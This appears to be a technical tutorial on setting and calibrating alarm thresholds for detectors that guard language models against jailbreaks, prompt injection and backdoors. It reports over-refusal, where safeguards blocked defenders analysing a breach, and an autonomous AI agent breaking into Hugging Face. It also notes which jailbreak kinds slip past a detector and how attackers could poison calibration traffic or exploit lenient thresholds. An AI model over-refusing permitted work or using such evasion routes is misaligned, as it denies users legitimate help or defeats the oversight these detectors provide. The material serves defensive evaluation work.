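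When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if a test is 99.9% accurate on harmless inputs. People tend to assume that an alarm from such a test is probably real, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a small computer network that has a couple of dozen users and one security officer. The network produces a million log records a day, which Axelsson grouped into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions.

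Suppose a network has two intrusions and about 100,000 harmless events a day. A detector that caught both intrusions and flagged 0.1% of harmless events would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. At a false alarm rate of 0.001%, it would raise about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it then caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would fall only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's performance is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that the anomaly detectors of the time had false alarm rates far too high for such a network.

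Detectors for language models have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested a prompt injection detector that ranked attacks above harmless inputs almost perfectly. The detector's precision was 89% when one input in ten was an attack, but only 7% when one in 1,000 was.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless input. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors meant to catch AI agents that an attacker has taken over. At a base rate of 2%, one detector's precision was 11.7% if the other cases were all plainly benign, but 3.9% if they were all hard negatives, meaning harmless cases that are difficult to tell from hijackings. An operator whose ordinary traffic looks unusually suspicious, such as a security research company, should expect the lower figure.

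Nobody knows the base rate of attacks precisely, and assumptions about it differ widely. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that monitor language models, assumes that about 8% of real user queries are malicious. At that rate, the detector in *PIDS-Bench* would have a precision of about 87%, compared with 7% if one query in 1,000 were malicious. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates.

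One way to raise the base rate is to run the check only where an attack would be worth the attacker's trouble, such as before a large bank transfer. If a bank checks only the riskiest tenth of its calls, and half the attacks are among them, the base rate among checked calls is five times the rate among all calls. The bank will miss the other half of the attacks.

A threshold can be right even when precision is low. In the example with a million inputs, suppose again that a miss does as much harm as 10,000 false alarms. The nine detections then prevent as much harm as 90,000 false alarms would cause, and the detector raises only 1,000, so it is well worth running even though more than 99% of its alarms are false.

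The calculation assumes that C_F is the same for the thousandth false alarm of the day as for the first. That may be true if an alarm triggers an automatic check that takes a fraction of a second. But if a person has to spend five minutes on each alarm, 1,009 alarms take 84 hours, and the security officer will soon start to ignore them (a later section discusses this). Real attacks are then missed even when the classifier detects them. Cárdenas suggests that operators who get more alarms than they can handle should raise C_F and recalculate the threshold.

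### Errors per request and errors per session

To interpret a false alarm rate, an operator needs to know whether it is measured per request or per session. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests to a chatbot, and a typical session has 50 requests. If the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless session has no false alarms is 0.999 to the power of 50, or 95.1%, so about 4.9% of harmless sessions will have at least one. To reduce that share to 0.1%, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.002% per request.

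False alarms are rarely independent. A nurse who asks 50 questions about drug doses may set off the alarm many times, while someone who asks for recipes never does. At the same rate per request, this clustering concentrates the false alarms in fewer sessions. The share of affected sessions has to be counted from real sessions, because it could be anywhere from 0.1%, if every request in an affected session sets off a false alarm, to 5%, if no session has more than one.

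*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) covers detectors that screen the text an AI agent receives from its tools, such as web pages and emails. It reports false alarms per piece of text and the share of whole tasks with at least one flag. If errors were independent, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would have an 18% chance of interrupting an agent that reads 20 harmless texts during a task.

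In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent works without asking for permission at each step, and a classifier can deny individual actions. The company's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found at least one denial in roughly 10% of sessions. Some of those denials were presumably correct, so this figure is not a false alarm rate. Denials can be rare per action but still common per session. If a session had 50 actions and denials were independent, a denial rate of only 0.2% per action would produce the 10% figure.

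The choice of unit can also make a worse detector look better. Cárdenas's buffer detector monitored every program on the system, while an earlier detector had monitored only the four programs that attackers targeted. Cárdenas's detector raised more false alarms but had a lower false alarm rate, because its false alarms were divided by a much larger number of harmless runs. Converting both detectors' rates into false alarms per day on the same traffic avoids this problem.

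The unit also affects misses. An attacker who sends ten requests gives the classifier ten chances to catch him, and a single alarm may be enough. But if the attack succeeds on the second request, an alarm on the ninth comes too late, so the operator has to decide in advance how early an alarm must come to count as a detection.

### Choosing when costs and base rate are uncertain

Few operators can say whether a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms or 100,000, but they can still rule out many thresholds. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* recommends drawing the convex hull of the ROC curve, which is the shape of a string stretched over the top of the curve. A threshold whose point lies below the hull never has the lowest expected cost, whatever the base rate and the relative costs of misses and false alarms.

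The ten-input example from the first section shows how much this helps. Only three of its ten thresholds can be best if false alarms cost anything at all:

| Threshold just below | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Best when the required slope is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2/5 | 0/5 | above 2 |
| 0.60 | 4/5 | 1/5 | between 0.5 and 2 |
| 0.30 | 5/5 | 3/5 | below 0.5 |

If one miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the middle threshold is best for any base rate of attacks from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,800, so an operator who knows the rate is in that range doesn't need a more exact estimate.

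Sometimes the best threshold varies across the range of plausible base rates. For any fixed threshold, the expected cost changes linearly with the base rate, so the worst case is at one end of the range. Cárdenas found that in most practical cases it is the top end, because misses cost so much more than false alarms. A cautious operator therefore sets the threshold for the highest plausible base rate.

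This caution can do more harm than good. Suppose a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the base rate is between one and ten attacks per million inputs, and the operator uses the FGSM detector at its 1% setting. Every million inputs produce about 10,000 false alarms. If those inputs include ten attacks, the detections prevent harm equivalent to about 57,700 false alarms, a large net gain. If they include only one attack, the detections prevent harm equivalent to about 5,800 false alarms on average, and the operator would have done better with no alarm.

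Some operators would rather look at the consequences of each threshold than assign a number to the harm of a miss. In *B-ROC Curves for the Assessment of Classifiers over Imbalanced Data Sets* (2006), Cárdenas and Baras introduced a graph for this purpose, the Bayesian ROC or B-ROC curve. It keeps the ROC curve's detection rate on the vertical axis but replaces the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis with the share of alarms that are false. That share depends on the base rate, so the graph has one curve for each base rate the operator thinks plausible.

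They argue that people cannot easily judge very small false alarm rates. An operator may not know whether 0.1% is much better than 0.5%, but she can easily picture nine out of ten alarms being a waste of time. To draw the curves, she takes each point on the ROC curve and applies the precision formula. The detector of Yun and colleagues gives the following figures against FGSM:

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that are false if 1 input in 10 is an attack | If 1 in 100 | If 1 in 1,000 |
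|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.7% | 1% | 13.5% | 63.2% | 94.5% |
| 86.8% | 5% | 34.1% | 85.1% | 98.3% |
| 95.4% | 10% | 48.5% | 91.2% | 99.1% |
| 99.3% | 25% | 69.4% | 96.1% | 99.6% |

An operator who wants at least half her alarms to be real could use the 10% setting if one input in ten were an attack. If only one in 100 were an attack, none of the four settings would meet that requirement. To choose a threshold, she also has to decide how many more false alarms she would accept to catch one more attack, which the graph can't tell her.

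Formulas that seem to avoid this judgement usually contain a hidden assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A common one picks the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. At that threshold the ROC curve has a slope of 1, which is right only if one miss is as bad as (1 − π)/π false alarms, or 99,999 of them when one input in 100,000 is an attack.

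Another method is to choose the threshold that maximises the intrusion detection capability, a measure of how much the alarms reduce uncertainty about which inputs are attacks. Its inventors wanted to avoid subjective costs, but Cárdenas showed that maximising it is equivalent to minimising cost with particular costs assigned to misses and false alarms. For one intrusion detector, the implied cost of a miss was about 59 times that of a false alarm.

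### Setting a false alarm budget

Many operators start from the number of false alarms they can investigate. If a system receives a million inputs a day and the team can investigate 50 false alarms a day, the false alarm rate can be at most 0.005%. The team then looks for the rule that catches the most attacks within that limit. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach.

The solution is again to flag the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios. Flagging one kind of input uses up budget in proportion to how common it is in harmless traffic, and adds detection in proportion to how common it is among attacks. The operator therefore catches the most attacks by starting with the inputs that add the most detection per unit of budget and continuing until the budget runs out. She needs only a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, which the next section covers,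 and doesn't have to know the base rate or how harmful each kind of error is.

Researchers often compare detectors at a false-alarm budget of 1%, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* does. That is convenient, but at that rate a detector that checks a million inputs a day raises 10,000 false alarms.

A false alarm budget also implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and the operator should check whether she agrees. Suppose she runs the FGSM detector at a false alarm rate of 5% and thinks one input in 1,000 is an attack. The slope of the curve is 7.3 just below this setting and 1.7 just above it, so the setting is the best of those measured only if a miss is between about 140 and 580 times as bad as a false alarm. If she thinks a miss is 10,000 times as bad, her budget is too small.

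### Whether a catastrophic miss justifies any number of false alarms

Some misses could be so harmful that almost any number of false alarms seems acceptable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes this argument for Claude Fable 5, which launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic expected this to frustrate many legitimate users, but accepted it because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". A false alarm also did fairly little harm, since the system passed the question to a less capable model. Blocking so broadly let the company release Fable 5 for other work weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a better classifier.

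The cost rule supports part of this argument. As C_M grows, the required likelihood ratio falls and the operator should flag more. But if C_M were infinite, the ratio would be zero and the operator would have to flag everything, which is the same as not offering the service. Anyone who offers the service has therefore assigned C_M a finite value.

The right threshold depends on the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm, multiplied by the base rate of attacks. If a miss did as much harm as a billion false alarms but only one request in ten billion were a dangerous attack, the required ratio would be about 10, as in the first example of this section. To set the threshold, the operator therefore needs to estimate how often people attempt the attack, even when a miss would be catastrophic. For the rarest attacks, that estimate may be little more than a guess.

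Critics of strict thresholds argue that false alarms can cause serious harm too. A false alarm during an attack does far more harm than one that interrupts a student's homework. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

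The attacking agent was built with OpenAI's technology, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik argues in the story that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models elsewhere. The classifier also can't screen users who switch to an unguarded model, so a stricter threshold can reduce the share of traffic it screens.

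There is little evidence that this happens on a large scale. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* quotes a malware analyst who was so impressed by the open-weight model Kimi K3 that he wondered why his team was still paying Anthropic. But he was praising the quality of its work, and low prices also attract users to Chinese models, so we can't tell from stories like this how many people left because of false alarms.

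The two sides disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. C_M is the harm that detection prevents, so it is small if a blocked attacker can get equally good help from another model. Anthropic says that people trying to make biological weapons could get capabilities from Fable 5 that they could not find anywhere else. If so, blocking them prevents a great deal of harm. If an open-weight model is nearly as capable, as Olejnik fears is true for hacking, blocking prevents less harm and the argument for a strict threshold is weaker.

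Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, wants AI companies to control who gets access to which capabilities instead of refusing everyone. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access.

The cost rule shows why separate thresholds can help. Suppose attacks are a tenth as common among verified security teams as among the public, and a false alarm does those teams 100 times as much harm. If the required likelihood ratio for the public is 10, the ratio for the teams is about 10,000, so the classifier should flag far fewer of their requests. But the lower base rate depends on verification. CNA reports that attackers have already tricked models by posing as defenders, so a user's claim to be one is not enough to justify the lenient threshold.

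## Setting the threshold from ordinary traffic

An operator who accepts a false alarm rate of 1% needs to find the score that 1% of harmless inputs exceed. She can estimate it from a sample of ordinary traffic, without any examples of attacks.

### The basic procedure

1. Collect harmless inputs that played no part in training the detector. These make up the calibration set.
2. Run the detector on each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
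3. Put the threshold at the score that a share α (alpha) of them exceed, where α is the false alarm budget. Statisticians call this score the (1 − α) quantile.

With 1,000 ordinary inputs and an allowed false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator sets the threshold just below the ten highest scores. If low scores are suspicious, as with the logit margin, the operator sets it just above the ten lowest.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this procedure for SAEgis, a detector of altered images sent to models that answer questions about pictures. SAEgis monitors 256 features of the model's internal activity that tend to switch on when an image has been attacked. Its score is the average number of these features active per part of the image. The researchers computed the score for 100 unaltered images and set the threshold at the 98%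 quantile, for a false-alarm budget of 2%. They needed attacked images to choose the 256 features, but not to set the threshold.

The threshold is set from ordinary traffic alone because nobody knows what attacks on a deployed system will look like. Attack data would not improve the estimate of the false alarm rate anyway, since that rate depends only on harmless inputs.

An operator who sets the threshold this way learns nothing about how many attacks the detector will miss. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three prompt injection detectors, including Llama Prompt Guard 2, at the 99% quantile of their scores on harmless prompts. At those thresholds, miss rates on several collections of attacks ranged from 1% to 97%. The missed attacks had average scores of about 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so the detectors rated many of them as clearly harmless.

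### The conformal version

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. Here it slightly corrects the basic procedure by setting the threshold, for *n* calibration inputs, at the score of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest (the brackets mean "round up"). The detector flags any new input that scores higher.

With 200 inputs and a budget of 1%, the formula gives 201 × 0.99 = 198.99, which rounds up to 199. The threshold is therefore the second-highest score in the calibration set.

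Suppose a new harmless input arrives from the same source as the other 200. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags the input only if its score is one of the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/201, or just under 1%. The same argument works for any detector and any sample size, and ties between scores can only lower the chance.

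The argument assumes that the calibration inputs and the live harmless inputs are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, so no one could use the scores to tell which inputs were live. The assumption fails if the live inputs come from different kinds of users than the calibration inputs did. It also fails if the detector was trained on the calibration inputs, because it will probably give them lower scores than new harmless ones.

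For very small samples, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores. With 50 inputs and a budget of 1%, the rank is 51, so the only safe threshold is one that no input can exceed. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) set a threshold this way with at most 50 hand-checked images, and their detector never raised an alarm. The calibration set needs at least 99 inputs for a budget of 1% and 999 for a budget of 0.1%.

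### How many harmless inputs are enough

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected, but she has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee does not rule out a company with an unlucky calibration set exceeding its false-alarm budget every day.

If the scores have no ties, the realised false alarm rate exactly follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. Its average is just under the budget α in every row below.

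| Calibration inputs | Budget | Standard deviation of the realised rate | Chance that the realised rate is over twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 0.70 points | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.31 points | under 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.10 points | negligible |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.10 points | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.03 points | under 1% |

The relative error in the false-alarm rate depends mostly on how many calibration scores should lie above the threshold. With 200 inputs and a target rate of 1%, that number is about two, so one unusual input can move the threshold a long way. Cutting the target rate to a tenth requires ten times as much data for the same relative precision.

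*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) says that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for a false alarm budget of 10%, where the standard deviation of the false alarm rate across calibration samples is about a tenth of the budget. At 0.1%, the standard deviation is as large as the budget, so this rule of thumb is unreliable for strict alarms.

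*The Poisoned Conversation* (2026) shows this spread in image-generating models that an attacker has trained to hide private information in their pictures. The researchers set 37 thresholds, one for each altered model, at the 99th percentile of scores on 250 clean images, and tested each on 250 more. The median false alarm rate was 0.8%, but only 24 of the 37 thresholds kept the rate within 1%, and one reached 4%. With samples this small, chance alone could easily produce such an outlier.

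An operator who wants more than an average can choose a higher threshold. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, first simulated the plain quantile method on 1,000 data sets with a budget of 5%. The true false alarm rate was within budget in only about half of them, and cross-validation did no better. Their solution is to choose δ (delta), the acceptable chance of going over budget, and take the lowest rank *k* for which

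P(at least *k* of *n* harmless scores fall below the true (1 − α) quantile) ≤ δ

The false alarm rate exceeds the budget only if the *k*-th score is below the true quantile, which means that at least *k* scores fell below it. This is the event in the formula, and its probability comes from the binomial distribution.

With 1,000 inputs, a budget of 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives the 996th score as the threshold instead of the 991st. Four calibration scores then lie above the threshold instead of nine, and the average false alarm rate is about 0.5%. The operator has to aim for half her budget to be 95% sure of staying within it, and she will miss some attacks that the lower threshold would have caught.

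The method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) inputs, even with the threshold set at the highest score. For δ = 5%, that is 59 inputs for a false-alarm budget α of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

The last figure also applies to checking an existing threshold. If the true false alarm rate were 0.1%, the chance of getting no alarms from 3,000 fresh harmless inputs would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So if none of the 3,000 inputs sets off the alarm, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If one does, the operator needs about 4,750 inputs in total, with no second alarm, to reach the same conclusion. Confirming the 0.005% budget from the previous section would take about 60,000 inputs without an alarm.

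These numbers are for independent inputs. Three thousand prompts from 100 users carry much less information than one prompt from each of 3,000 users, because people tend to repeat themselves.

### When the calibration prompts differ from real users' prompts

More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if it comes from the wrong source. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested how much the source matters for jailbreak detectors.

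They ran five detectors on each of four open-weight language models, for 20 combinations:

- MTK compares a prompt's internal representation at each layer of the language model with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on the prompt would change the model.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's internal states.
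- The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal representations of MTK's reference prompts.
- Windowed perplexity, the only one that ignores the model's internals, measures how improbable the prompt's wording is.

For each combination, Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold at the 95% quantile of scores on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of what real people typed into chatbots. They removed duplicates and kept the calibration and test prompts separate. The budget was 5%, and these are the false alarm rates on ToxicChat:

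| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's false alarm rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5% for other Dolly prompts. An engineer who tested the threshold only on prompts like the calibration set would have thought it was working.

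With only 200 calibration prompts, some of the excess could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that a rate would exceed about 9% by chance only one time in 20. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that, and most of the excesses remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

They also recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set. This gave a lower false alarm rate than the Dolly threshold, so the Dolly set's small size could not explain the gap.

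The pattern held on WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations went over budget. Software had labelled the WildChat prompts harmless and may have missed some attacks, but removing those with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference.

MTK and the linear probe give Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so the 95% quantile of the Dolly scores is too low a threshold, and many more than 5% of real prompts exceed it. Part of the reason may be that 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. The calibration prompts were different ones, but they were similar to the prompts these two detectors used as examples of harmless input. That can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and also went well over the false-alarm budget.

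The remedy is to calibrate on traffic that resembles the live traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, the false alarm rates on other ToxicChat prompts were between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not perfectly. ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate a particular company's traffic, so an operator should use her own logs if she can.

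The detectors also caught far fewer attacks at the correct thresholds. MTK's average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3, with large differences between types of attack, which the next section covers. The 96.5% detection rate on Llama-2 had come with a false alarm rate of 23.6% on real users, instead of the 5% the engineer had planned for.

*SpecGuard* (2026) found the same problem in a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger. The detector is for systems that speed up a language model by having another model draft text, which the main model accepts or rejects piece by piece. The acceptance rate drops sharply when a trigger is present, so a low rate raises the alarm. But the normal rate is high for structured tasks and lower and more variable for news summaries, so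 a threshold set on structured tasks could flag many ordinary summaries.

In all four kinds of traffic tested, the average rate with a trigger was far below the normal range. Each kind of traffic needed a new threshold, but the same detector worked for all of them. An operator whose false alarms jump after a change of users should therefore try recalibrating the threshold before retraining the detector. A later section covers how to notice such changes after launch.

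### Harmless inputs that resemble attacks

Even a representative calibration set contains some inputs that are much harder than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests, reports a false alarm rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA.

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's harmless requests are like the GPQA questions and the other 98% are like the MMLU questions. The overall false alarm rate is then about 2.0%, which might be within budget. But the classifier blocks one in four of the GPQA-like requests, which come from chemists, and these account for about a quarter of all false alarms.

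Hard requests should appear in the calibration set about as often as they do in live traffic. Leaving them out would make the threshold too low and cause more false alarms than the operator has budgeted for, while including nothing else would make it so high that many attacks would get through. A separate set of only hard requests is still useful because it shows who will get most of the false alarms.

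*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an open-weight prompt classifier, describes a systematic way to write such requests. For each kind of harm, the classifier's designers listed the legitimate activities that share its vocabulary. A question about accelerants and ignition points, for example, might come from an arsonist, a fire investigator or a fire science student. The designers used the lists to generate training data, and nearly half of the 1.26 million training and test prompts are harmless but close to a harmful topic. An operator could use the same lists to write test prompts.

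Hard cases can also show that the detector itself needs improving. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, larger classifiers generally had lower false alarm rates on the chemistry questions at the same robustness.

### Attacks in the calibration set

Live traffic is the best source of calibration data, but it may already contain attacks. Suppose 1,000 logged inputs include 20 attacks, all with higher scores than the 980 harmless inputs. With a false-alarm budget of 1%, the conformal threshold is the 991st-lowest score, which belongs to one of the attacks. The detector will raise almost no false alarms but will miss about half of future attacks like these, although a lower threshold could have caught them all.

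The low false alarm rate means that the operator is using less of her false alarm budget than she intended, though she might take it as good news.

Bashari and colleagues measured this effect with CIFAR-10 photographs as the ordinary inputs and pictures from six other collections as the outliers. Outliers are unusual inputs, not deliberate attacks, but high-scoring ones affect the threshold in the same way. The table gives averages over the six collections for a budget of 1%. The last column compares detection with the result of leaving the calibration set unchanged.

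| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarm rate with 1% outliers | False alarm rate with 5% outliers | Relative detection with 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove the highest scores unchecked | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Check the 50 highest scores by hand and remove the outliers | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Remove every outlier (requires perfect labels) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |

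Removing the highest scores unchecked gives a false alarm rate more than three times the budget, which is the only reason it seems to give by far the best detection. The researchers removed exactly as many inputs as there were outliers, but some of the removed inputs were harmless ones with high scores, which should determine where the threshold goes. Checking the 50 highest scores by hand recovered most of the lost detection without going over budget.

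The sample has to be screened for attacks unless the false-alarm budget is much larger than the share of attacks in it. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and the budget is 1%, the attacks barely move the threshold. But for half of all alarms to be real, the budget must be about as low as the base rate of attacks. The unscreened sample then contains about as many attacks as there should be harmless inputs above the threshold, so somebody has to check the top-scoring inputs.

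Contamination lowers the false alarm rate only if attacks usually score higher than harmless inputs. If many attacks get low scores, they pull the threshold down and false alarms rise. An attacker who knows that the operator calibrates on live traffic could also send many suspicious inputs to push the threshold up before the real attack.

### Separate thresholds for different groups of users

Suppose 90% of a service's harmless requests are in English and set off the alarm 0.5% of the time, while the other 10% are in Welsh and set it off 5.5% of the time. The overall false alarm rate is 1%, so the service is within budget, but Welsh speakers get 11 times as many false alarms per request.

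Mondrian calibration, the conformal remedy, sorts the calibration inputs into groups and computes a threshold for each group from its own scores. The guarantee then holds within each group, as long as its calibration inputs and live inputs are exchangeable. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) shows the difference on six groups of ordinary particle collisions. For each event, the method computes the share of calibration events that look at least as unusual, which should average 0.5 for ordinary events. With pooled calibration, the average ranged from 0.66 in one group to 0.33 in another, where ordinary events looked suspicious. Calibrating each group separately brought the average to 0.5 in all six.

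Splitting the calibration data by group makes each threshold less precise. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), the groups had between 32 and 355 calibration examples. With 32 examples, no conformal threshold exists for a false alarm budget below 1/33, or about 3%. *Beyond Procedure* (2026), a paper on fairness in conformal prediction, warns that noise in the thresholds of small groups can increase the differences between groups that calibrating each group separately was supposed to remove.

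*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* tests a compromise that averages each group's own threshold with the overall one. The weights depend on group size, so large groups rely almost entirely on their own data and small groups mostly on the overall threshold. For example, a weight of n/(n + 100) on the group's own threshold would be 0.24 for a group of 32 and 0.78 for a group of 355. The averaged threshold is less erratic, but it loses the exact guarantee for each group.

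Separate thresholds still provide protection only on average over possible calibration sets. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) examines software that analyzes videos of gallbladder surgery and confirms when the surgeon has a clear enough view to cut safely. Calibrating by group removed most of the extra false confirmations in videos on which experts disagreed. But when the researchers repeated the calibration on resampled data, the system exceeded at least one group's limit 19% to 32% of the time. A stricter rule, designed to hold with high probability, confirmed only 6 of 62 adequate views in time, compared with 11 for the group thresholds.

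The operator also has to decide which groups to use. Language is easy to recognise, but attackers can choose which one they write in, so a lenient threshold for Welsh gives them a reason to write in Welsh. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) advises companies that buy safety classifiers to ask for error rates by language and dialect instead of averages. It also advises against considering the work of reducing one community's false alarms finished until someone has measured how well the system still protects that community. Measuring that protection requires examples of attacks.

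## Measuring the attacks that get through

An operator who sets a threshold from ordinary traffic knows its false alarm rate but not its miss rate. To find the miss rate, the operator has to run attacks against the finished detector and count how many it fails to flag.

### Running the test

An evaluator should fix the threshold before she runs the attacks. If she sees the results first, she may move it just far enough to catch the attacks in her collection, and the detection rate she measures will then be higher than the rate for attacks she hasn't collected. If she changes the threshold after seeing the results, she needs new attacks and ordinary inputs to measure both error rates again.

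Anyone choosing a threshold also has to decide what counts as an attack getting through. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters that protect language models from jailbreaks, uses two measures. The first is the share of attacks that the filter lets through, and the second is the share that get past the filter and produce a harmful answer. The second is lower if the language model refuses some requests on its own. The first is better for judging a threshold, while the second is closer to the harm that users could do.

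Counting harmful answers requires judging each one, and automated judges can mark far too many as harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that one automated judge had marked as harmful and found that only 3 contained harm that a person could act on. They therefore based their detection rates on the prompts that each detector flagged.

### Detection rates for each kind of attack

An average detection rate can hide an attack that nearly always works, so the operator should measure the rate for each kind of attack separately. The table gives some results for MTK, the jailbreak detector that compares a prompt's internal representations with those of reference prompts. The thresholds come from real users' prompts, with a false-alarm budget of 5%.

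| Attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all 12 kinds | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

On every model, at least one attack gets past the detector about 90% of the time or more. Llama-3 has the best average, but MTK caught only one of 500 SAA prompts on it. The attacks that get through most often also differ between models, so an operator can't rely on results from someone else's model.

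The average would predict real performance only if attackers used all twelve kinds equally often. They are more likely to switch to whichever kind works. If everyone attacking Llama-2 used Zulu, MTK would catch 3.4% of attacks instead of 57%. The average also depends on how the tester groups the attacks into kinds. Three of the twelve kinds are versions of one attack, PAP, so PAP makes up a quarter of the average.

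Improving detection of one kind of attack can reduce detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA and set a new threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the average for the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of SAA also fell. An engineer who retested only SAA would have missed the losses on the other eleven.

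Even the 100% for SAA on Mistral depends on the choice of reference prompts. When the researchers drew different ones at random and kept everything else the same, the figure ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a miss

On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA prompts but caught only 11.4% of them. Most SAA prompts score in a narrow band above about 94% of harmless prompts, which makes the AUROC high. But the threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts lies just above most of that band, so it misses most of the attacks.

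A slightly lower threshold would have caught every SAA input. Detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The operator would have trouble finding the right setting in advance, even though the trade-off might look favorable. In a test on 500 harmless prompts, those two rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms. If she counts 27, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 3.7% to 7.7%, so her sample is too small to show reliably which side of the band her threshold is on.

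AUROC can also rank detectors in the wrong order for the false alarm rates an operator can afford. These figures are averages over the twelve kinds of attack:

| Detector | Model | AUROC | Detection at a 1% budget | Detection at a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Llama-3 | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe | Llama-3 | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| MTK | Llama-2 | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% |
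| Windowed perplexity | Llama-2 | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |

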